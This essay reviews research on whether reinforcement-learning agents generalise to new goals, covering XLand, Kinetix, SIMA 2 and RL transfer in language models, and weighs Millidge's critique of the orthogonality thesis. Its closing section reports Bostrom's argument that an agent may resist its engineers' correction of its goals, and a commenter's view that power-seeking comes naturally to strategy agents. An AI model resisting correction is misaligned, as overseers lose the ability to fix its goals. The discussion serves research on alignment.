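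Bauer and colleagues compared AdA with people on 30 hand-written tasks. Both improved with practice, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as the human one, especially over the first few attempts. People solved a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which rarely happens in XLand. AdA solved some that people could not, probably because the controls were demanding. The scores are hard to compare because the human players reported lag and the researchers measured everyone against a fine-tuned AdA. The speed of improvement is more informative, although AdA, unlike the people, had already had centuries of simulated practice on similar tasks.

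### What made AdA better

Larger networks did better, particularly on harder tasks and when given more attempts. The researchers varied AdA's main component, a transformer, from 6 million to 265 million parameters, and performance improved roughly as a power law. For a fixed amount of computation, however, the largest network was not always best.

A longer memory helped too. The researchers varied the length of AdA's memory between 600 and 4,200 steps. Performance over five attempts kept improving even when the memory was already long enough in theory to cover all five, which lasted at most 1,500 steps in total. Agents trained on at most six attempts stopped improving after about 13 attempts. Agents trained on up to 24 attempts, with a longer memory, kept improving for more than 30 minutes.

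Expanding the training pool from 200 million tasks to 25 billion also raised scores on new tasks, and the larger of two networks gained more. Bauer and colleagues suggest that large networks are prone to overfitting a smaller pool. The improvement beyond 200 million tasks favours the view that the agents cover a wide family of tasks rather than having a general ability to pursue goals. However, the larger pool had 12.5 times as many worlds as well as ten times as many games, so some of the improvement may have come from better navigation.

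The large network also needed a teacher, a small agent that was already trained. When trained from scratch, the 265-million-parameter version did much worse than one with 23 million parameters. It did better than that smaller network if it spent its first 4 billion steps learning partly by imitating the teacher. Imitation helped even when the student was the same size as its teacher and the teacher's training was counted in the total. The researchers suspect that networks form poor internal representations early in training and have trouble replacing them, much like the simulated robots that never recovered from overfitting to their first 100 steps.

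AdA could also learn from a demonstration, even though it had never trained with one. When a fine-tuned agent controlled AdA's character during the first attempt, AdA did better on later attempts than it did without the demonstration, but not as well as the demonstrator.

These results mainly concern new dynamics. AdA receives its goal as an input, as the original XLand agent did, and has to discover how the objects behave. If it combines the wrong objects and then tries others, it is pursuing the same objective with better information.

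### New bodies and scenes with one objective

In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) went further in varying everything except the objective. They generated tens of millions of 2D physics tasks from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. A task might involve a walking robot, a car, a pinball table or a lunar lander. In every task, the agent earns 1 for making a green shape touch a blue one and loses 1 if the green shape touches a red one. It also gets a small reward for bringing green and blue closer together.

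Many random tasks are trivial or impossible, so the researchers preferred those with a high value of

p (1 − p)

where p is the agent's current success rate. This is 0.25 for a task the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves nine times in ten, and 0 for one it always or never solves.

After 5 billion training steps, the agents were tested on 74 levels designed by people. With frozen weights, they solved most of the small levels and some of the medium ones, but improved only slowly and unevenly on the large ones. Fine-tuning on the large levels generally worked much better than training from scratch. It let an agent complete hard versions of a hopping task and a walking task, which fresh networks could not do consistently. But on one level with a thruster and large obstacles, the pretrained agent learned more slowly than a fresh network.

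In a level called Car-Ramp, a car must reverse away from its target to build up enough speed to jump a gap. Reversing reduces the reward at first, and a network trained from scratch never reached the target in a billion steps. The pretrained agent succeeded about 5% of the time without having trained on the level, and a little fine-tuning made it reliable. Matthews and colleagues stress that pretraining made this kind of difference on only two of the 74 levels.

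*Kinetix* used the same reward function throughout, even for tasks that may look like different goals, such as hopping and playing pinball. It therefore shows that varied training can make an agent's skill less dependent on one body or scene, but it does not test whether the skill carries over to a new objective.

### What counts as a new goal

XLand does vary the reward, and Stooke and colleagues defined a way to measure by how much. They listed every possible combination of true and false relations, and took the distance between two goals to be the share of these combinations in which one goal gives a reward and the other does not. With only two relations, "hold the purple sphere" and "be near the yellow sphere", there are four combinations. If all four are possible, some distances from the goal "hold the purple sphere" are as follows:

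| New goal | Distance |
|---|---|
| Hold the purple sphere and be near the yellow sphere | 0.25 |
| Hold the purple sphere or be near the yellow sphere | 0.25 |
| Be near the yellow sphere | 0.5 |
| Do not hold the purple sphere | 1 |

By this measure, a goal is farthest from its opposite. The change from Hex to Misère Hex was also a complete reversal, and the Hex network lost every game. XLand agents can handle reversals because their training contains so many of them. The list of relations includes each relation's opposite, and the reward in the first two generations made agents practise undoing what they had just done. Distance on this scale is therefore a poor guide to how difficult a new objective will be, and whether the agent has learned what each part of the goal means matters more.

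Every held-out goal in XLand is a new combination of relations from the training list. Since the reward depends only on which relations are true at a given moment, there is no way to tell an agent to visit every room once, carry a cube slowly or hold a sphere only after touching the red floor, even though it might be physically able to do all of these things.

Stooke and colleagues also studied what the network represents by grouping its activations into clusters and checking which facts about the world the clusters could predict with at least 80% accuracy. The clusters predicted whether the agent was in a rewarding state, even though it never receives its reward as an input. They did not predict whether each relation in the goal was true, including those in options the agent was not pursuing. The agent's knowledge of its surroundings therefore seems to depend on what it is trying to do,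 although a more sensitive method might have found the missing information.

### Leaving out part of the vocabulary

A harder test would remove some of the words from training. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *XLand-MiniGrid*, did something close to this in a simplified version of XLand that runs much faster. The agent moves around a grid and can pick up, put down and combine objects. In their main experiments, the agent could not see the rules or the goal. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the same environment, describes goal types such as holding an object, being near an object, or having two objects next to each other. The agent receives a reward only at the end, if it has met the goal.

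Nikulin and colleagues trained agents with a simple recurrent memory and gave them 25 attempts at each test task. When they left some types of goal out of training and tested the agents on those types, the agents performed much worse than they had in training. The gap remained even on the easiest set of tasks, where the agent does not have to transform any objects first. An agent that has never earned a reward for holding an object may not try holding one, just as the corridor agent searched only the two ends.

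This is the most direct evidence here that broad training does not prepare an agent for a new kind of goal, but it has limits. The agents were much simpler than AdA, and even with no goal types left out and a trillion steps of training, they were far from optimal on the hardest set of tasks. The goal was also hidden, so the test combined the difficulty of working out the goal with the difficulty of achieving it.

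The agents might still have failed if they had received the goal as an input, because an unfamiliar input can be useless. *Contextual Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Reef Monitoring* (2026) shows this in a small experiment. An agent on a grid had to find an object of a certain colour and avoid the others. Its input included a code of six numbers, with a 1 for the target colour and 0 for the rest. It trained with red, green, yellow and grey targets and was tested with blue and purple ones.

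A deep Q-network did no better on the new colours at the end of training than at the beginning. A second design, which combines several specialised networks, got significantly worse during training, apparently because it confidently followed its old strategies and ran into the wrong objects. Much of this happened because the number for blue in the code was 0 throughout training. An update to a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so training never adjusted the weights that multiplied that number. The agent could already find coloured objects, but it had no way to connect "blue" in the code with blue on the grid.

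Agents adapt more easily when new tasks combine familiar parts in new ways. Seth and colleagues trained agents in Banyan to combine objects to make a goal object. They also tested agents in a continuous environment, where the agent moves objects by bumping into them and combines two of them by getting both inside a special third object. When the recipes changed, the success rate dropped by about 0.95 for agents trained on one recipe and by about 0.5 for agents trained on 1,000. In Banyan, varied training also made an agent's value estimates for new tasks more accurate from the start, which helps explain why it adapted better. The way objects combine stayed the same across Banyan's tasks, so what the agent had learned about one recipe could remain true in another.

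Even when agents set their own goals, designers still limit what those goals can be. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026), which also uses *XLand-MiniGrid* for testing, first trains an agent on goals it sets itself. The researchers, however, decide which features of a situation can count as a goal. The paper acknowledges that this choice favours some behaviours over others, and so affects how hard it is for the agent to generalise to the test goals.

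Another way to widen the vocabulary is to start from a model that has already learned language. DeepMind's later agent SIMA 2 uses the company's Gemini model and can solve problems in several 3D virtual worlds. In *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, the NYU games researcher Julian Togelius calls this an interesting result and says previous attempts to train systems to play multiple games had not succeeded. That seems a little harsh, since XLand's agents did play many games, although all of them had the same controls, physics and list of relations. SIMA 2 is less relevant to end-to-end training, because Gemini had learned what many words mean before the agent played anything.

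## What the results imply about separating competence from goals

XLand's agents could switch goals immediately, but only after training on millions of tasks. This requirement matters to debates about the orthogonality thesis, because intelligence might be compatible with any goal in principle even if a trained agent is hard to redirect.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is one that the agent pursues for its own sake. He argues that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal, so a superintelligent agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island.

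Bostrom concedes that a very simple agent may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and that an agent that can modify itself may not stay intelligent for long if it badly wants to be stupid. He also limits the thesis to logical possibility, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligent agent a goal of their choice, even if they knew how to make it intelligent.

### Why separation might be expensive

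In 2023 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Orthogonality is expensive* that real agents seldom keep their goals separate from their competence. His argument is about orthogonality at runtime, which means that a single agent could switch between arbitrary goals while operating. He distinguishes this from orthogonality in design, which means that someone could build an agent for any goal.

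Millidge's first premise is that amortised policies and value functions, unlike the parts of a factored agent, depend on the reward that trained them. Designers accept this because using plans stored in a network's weights takes much less computation than planning afresh at every step. End-to-end training ties the agent to its reward even more closely, since the network learns only what it needs to know about the world to earn that reward. To stay ready for any goal, an agent would have to learn and store much that its present goal does not require, and do without shortcuts that suit only that goal. Millidge concludes that we should neither expect full separation by default nor treat it as an ideal. Designers instead choose how much flexibility to give up for efficiency at a particular goal.

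### How well the premises hold up

Many results support the premise that stored policies and values depend on the reward. The clearest evidence comes from the Hex network, which lost every game once the winning condition was reversed.

Storing plans also takes less computation than planning each decision, as long as the objective stays the same for long enough. Suppose that planning a decision takes 101 units of computation, using a trained policy takes 1, and training the policy takes a million. The policy saves 100 units per decision, so it makes up for its training after 10,000 decisions. If the objective changes every 1,000 decisions and each change means training a new policy, planning uses less computation. But if fine-tuning takes only a twentieth as much computation as the original training, the policy makes up for each change after 500 decisions and again uses less than planning.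 The saving per decision can be large in practice. Meta Motivo, for example, controlled a simulated humanoid far faster than a planner could.

Reward training does not ensure that a network keeps information irrelevant to the reward, but it does not necessarily erase it either. Letcher and colleagues recovered a usable world model from an agent's values, so Millidge's claim that such information "is ignored and cannot be recovered" is too strong. A network can also learn missing information later, if it is still able to learn and its observations contain what it needs.

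How much performance an agent loses by being general depends on how wide a range of objectives the designer wants it to cover. Zheng and colleagues' proof rules out an exact representation for every reward in a robot with continuous movements, but an agent can lose much less by covering a wide, limited range of objectives. Meta Motivo scored well below specialists, while the multi-task agents that Nauman and colleagues trained generally matched or beat specialists. Larger networks seem to lose less performance when covering many objectives.

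Millidge also appeals to the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. This argument is weak because people want agents for a small and closely related set of problems. For example, almost any task for a household robot requires it to move around without falling over. Bostrom's point about storage is more relevant. He suggests that an agent may have reason to discard part of its goals if that part takes a lot of resources to store and will probably never matter. The same reasoning applies to a designer deciding which future objectives an agent should be ready for.

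### Replies to Millidge

A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* replied that the orthogonality thesis is only about which agents are possible. Soemers and colleagues trained strong players of both Hex and Misère Hex with the same algorithm, so one method can produce competence at opposite goals. The failure of a frozen network to switch between the two games does not count against the thesis. Millidge accepted that his title was misleading, moved the distinction between design and runtime from a footnote into the main text, and suggested "well factoredness" as a name for his subject. His argument still matters to anyone who wants to redirect an existing agent rather than train a new one.

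Another commenter pointed out that only a very weak form of orthogonality is needed for dangerously misaligned AI to be the default. An agent with a single harmful goal is dangerous even if it cannot switch to another.

One could also reply that competence may be reusable even if a frozen agent cannot apply it to a new objective. After further training, the Hex network won nearly all its games of Misère Hex, and Rusu and colleagues' fine-tuned Atari agents usually beat networks trained from scratch on the new version for the same number of steps. If fine-tuning is usually this effective, engineers have less need for separate components.

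Millidge's side can answer that a fully factored agent needs no further training when someone replaces its reward function. Fine-tuning needs a source of rewards and a safe place to practise, and it is hard to predict how much training it will take. Sometimes it fails altogether, as it did for the robot arm that had learned to sweep.

Agents trained on many goals are easier to redirect, which is evidence against the claim that reward-trained networks are inherently inflexible. But Millidge claims that flexibility takes extra resources, and these agents did need varied training. Even with it, Nikulin and colleagues' agents did much worse on types of goal that were missing from their training. Millidge's side of the argument still has to explain why the multi-task agents performed only slightly worse than specialists. If larger networks keep reducing that gap, flexibility may still take substantial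 resources, but only a small share of those needed to build a capable agent.

### Agents built on pretrained models

Millidge's main examples learn everything from reward. Many newer agents instead start as large models trained on text and images, and reinforcement learning is only the last stage.

One example is DeepMind's SIMA 2, which follows instructions in 3D video games. The SIMA Team (*SIMA 2*, 2025) started with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's general-purpose model, and trained it to imitate recordings of people playing. They mixed in some of Gemini's original training data so that the model would keep its other abilities. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks that each consisted of a saved game, a written instruction and a function that checked whether the agent had succeeded. The agent sees the screen and writes its keyboard and mouse actions as text.

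A user can change SIMA 2's objective by writing a sentence. When told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it identified the red house and went there. It could also follow instructions in French, German and Chinese, although its gameplay training was entirely in English. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, learned language only from annotated gameplay, so it was limited to the vocabulary in that data.

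The SIMA Team also tested both agents on two games that it had left out of the gameplay training. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1 completed only two kinds of task. Gemini's training data probably included a lot about Minecraft, so the team also used ASKA, a recent game about building a Viking village. SIMA 2 did clearly better there too. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of pretraining, because the agents also differed in other ways.

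Pretraining alone did not make Gemini a competent player. Without gameplay training, Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of tasks in the training games, and the more powerful Gemini Pro in 7.0%. SIMA 2 therefore seems to have learned much of its understanding of goals in pretraining and most of its skill with the controls in gameplay training.

The later training also lowered SIMA 2's scores on general tests. The table shows the drops as percentages of the original model's scores.

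| Test | After imitation | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Graduate-level science | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The SIMA Team calls this a minor regression, which seems to understate the decline in mathematics and science. Still, SIMA 2 kept most of its general ability while learning to play games.

A pretrained model can also turn a written goal into a reward. In the game ASKA, SIMA 2 attempted a fixed set of tasks, and Gemini scored videos of its attempts from 0 to 100. After several rounds of training on this experience, SIMA 2 scored above 50, the threshold for success, across the whole set. Nobody had to program a reward for each task, although the agent still had to practise.

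### Does reward training carry over?

Reward training in one domain could make a pretrained model better in general or more specialised. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 reward-trained language models with the versions they started from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the domains used for training and fell by 3.19 points in others. Results varied widely between models. One coding model gained 30 points on coding and lost 23 elsewhere, while a larger model from the same family gained about 25 points on coding and 24 elsewhere.

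To remove differences between models, they also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a different domain (mathematics, coding or knowledge-based reasoning). Training on mathematics also helped with coding, but training on either one didn't help with knowledge-based questions, such as legal and medical ones. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), training on mathematics improved coding and science only marginally, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

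Agents that act over many steps show a similar pattern. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models, each in one of five text environments, including an online shop, a household and a crafting game. The larger model improved by an average of about 41 points in the environment where it trained, but only 3.4 in the others. Training in a grid world called BabyAI reduced its score in the shop from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list.

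Retraining worked much better. An agent trained in the shop and then on crafting scored 82.50 on crafting, slightly more than the 80.88 of an agent trained on crafting alone. Its score in the shop fell only from 86.50 to 86.32. This is far less forgetting than Wołczyk and colleagues observed in their robots, perhaps because a pretrained model needs smaller changes to learn a new task.

The amount of specialisation also depends on the training environment. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that performance in unfamiliar environments fell as reward training continued. Training on Sokoban nevertheless prepared agents for a simulated science laboratory better than training in a household simulation did, although the household tasks look more like the laboratory ones. Adding irrelevant details to the agent's observations also improved its performance in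 other environments. Liu and colleagues argue that richer observations force the agent to learn to pick out the information it needs.

Most of these studies change the tasks and the reward together. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied them separately. Two of its runs trained the same model on 5,000 prompts. One used mathematics problems and an automatic answer checker, and the other used chat prompts and a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people would prefer. On a standard mathematics test, the original model scored 71.6%, the mathematics run 79.8% and the chat run 79.2%. On a test of open-ended conversation, they scored 4.3%, 29.9% and 61.2% respectively.

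Training for good conversation therefore improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but the reverse was not true. The two objectives may overlap, since Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may partly measure whether an answer is correct and well reasoned. When they kept the mathematics prompts and replaced the answer checker with the reward model, the results changed little. The choice of reward mattered more when the prompts allowed different kinds of good answer.

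*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) links transfer to the model's pretraining data. Transfer is strong between mathematics, coding and science, which are common in that data, and minimal for abstract logic, which is less common. This suggests that reward training partly brings out abilities the model already has.

A commenter on Millidge's post predicted something like this. The commenter wrote that pretrained models can pursue any goal that is plausible given their training data, which covers most goals a person might have, and that some of this flexibility probably survives reinforcement learning. A defender of Millidge's view could reply that this flexibility is expensive, because developers have to pay for pretraining that teaches the model an enormous amount no single task requires. But they pay for it once and can then use the model for many objectives.

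### Learning mainly from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton want agents to rely much less on human data. Silver led the development of AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at Go, and Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people is unlikely to produce superhuman ability in many important fields. They want agents to learn over long periods from the results of their own actions, with rewards based on measured outcomes. For an agent that teaches Spanish, for example, the reward might depend on the student's exam results instead of an expert's opinion of the lessons.

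Silver and Sutton acknowledge that users do not seem able to steer an agent with a single fixed reward. They propose making the reward function a neural network that takes in the user's requests and feedback along with measurements of the world. If the user asks for help getting fitter, the network might base the reward on heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user is unhappy with the results, the network adjusts how it combines these measurements.

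Changing the reward does not immediately change the agent's behavior, however. Suppose a fitness agent receives one point of reward for every thousand steps the user takes. A plan with midnight walks gives 12,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep, and a plan with morning walks gives 8,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep. The agent learns values of 12 and 8 for these plans and recommends midnight walks. After the user complains of tiredness, the reward becomes one point per hour of sleep plus half a point per thousand steps. The midnight plan is now worth 11 and the morning plan 12, but an agent acting on its stored values would keep recommending midnight walks until it learned the new values.

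Silver and Sutton also want agents to plan with a world model, which would help if the model predicted sleep and steps separately. Training on relabelled rewards could also help, because the agent could practise with other combinations of the same measurements before anyone asked for them. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that Silver and Sutton do not explain how the reward network would work, including which observations should count as rewards and which should take priority when two conflict.

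Both men have since started companies. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company was valued at $5 billion by September 2026 and had recruited several Google DeepMind veterans. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Computer Weekly, 2026) describes the company as an "anti-LLM" (large language model) developer.

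Richard Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen in July to start Oak Lab, which wants to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills during new training, "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The experiments by Dohare and colleagues support a narrower claim, that this method keeps a network able to learn. Retaining old skills is a separate problem. Abbas and colleagues restored their Atari agent's ability to learn, but it still forgot old skills.

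### Correcting and repurposing an agent

Bostrom argues that an intelligent agent generally has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it will do more to achieve them in future if it still has them. An agent given the wrong goal might therefore resist its engineers' attempts to correct it. The transfer experiments do not test this, because a Hex or Atari network cannot foresee that someone will change its reward. When fine-tuning failed, the causes were problems such as poor exploration and unhelpful features.

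If Millidge is right, correcting a specialised agent's goal may mean retraining much of its competence too. This would also make it harder for someone who stole a useful agent to turn it to a harmful purpose. Millidge himself concludes that the overhead of generality will help determine whether a few general AI systems or a very large number of specialised ones dominate.

A commenter on his post infers that agents are easiest to align with goals close to what they were trained to do. If so, developers could make a chat model friendly fairly easily, but would have more trouble with an agent trained to win long strategic games, because seeking power comes more naturally to it. Alignment would then become harder as developers move from chat models towards agents that plan over long periods.

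Silver and Sutton are more optimistic about correction. They argue that if an agent was making too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They accept that this doesn't guarantee alignment. They also expect people to have fewer opportunities to intervene in such agents' actions, and think the agents might be harder to interpret.

The results suggest that the slow pace of real-world experience could limit both how fast AI systems improve themselves and how fast they can be corrected. Rusu and colleagues fine-tuned their Atari agents for 10 million steps, which a simulator can run quickly. An agent that took one action per second in the real world would need about 116 days to take that many steps.
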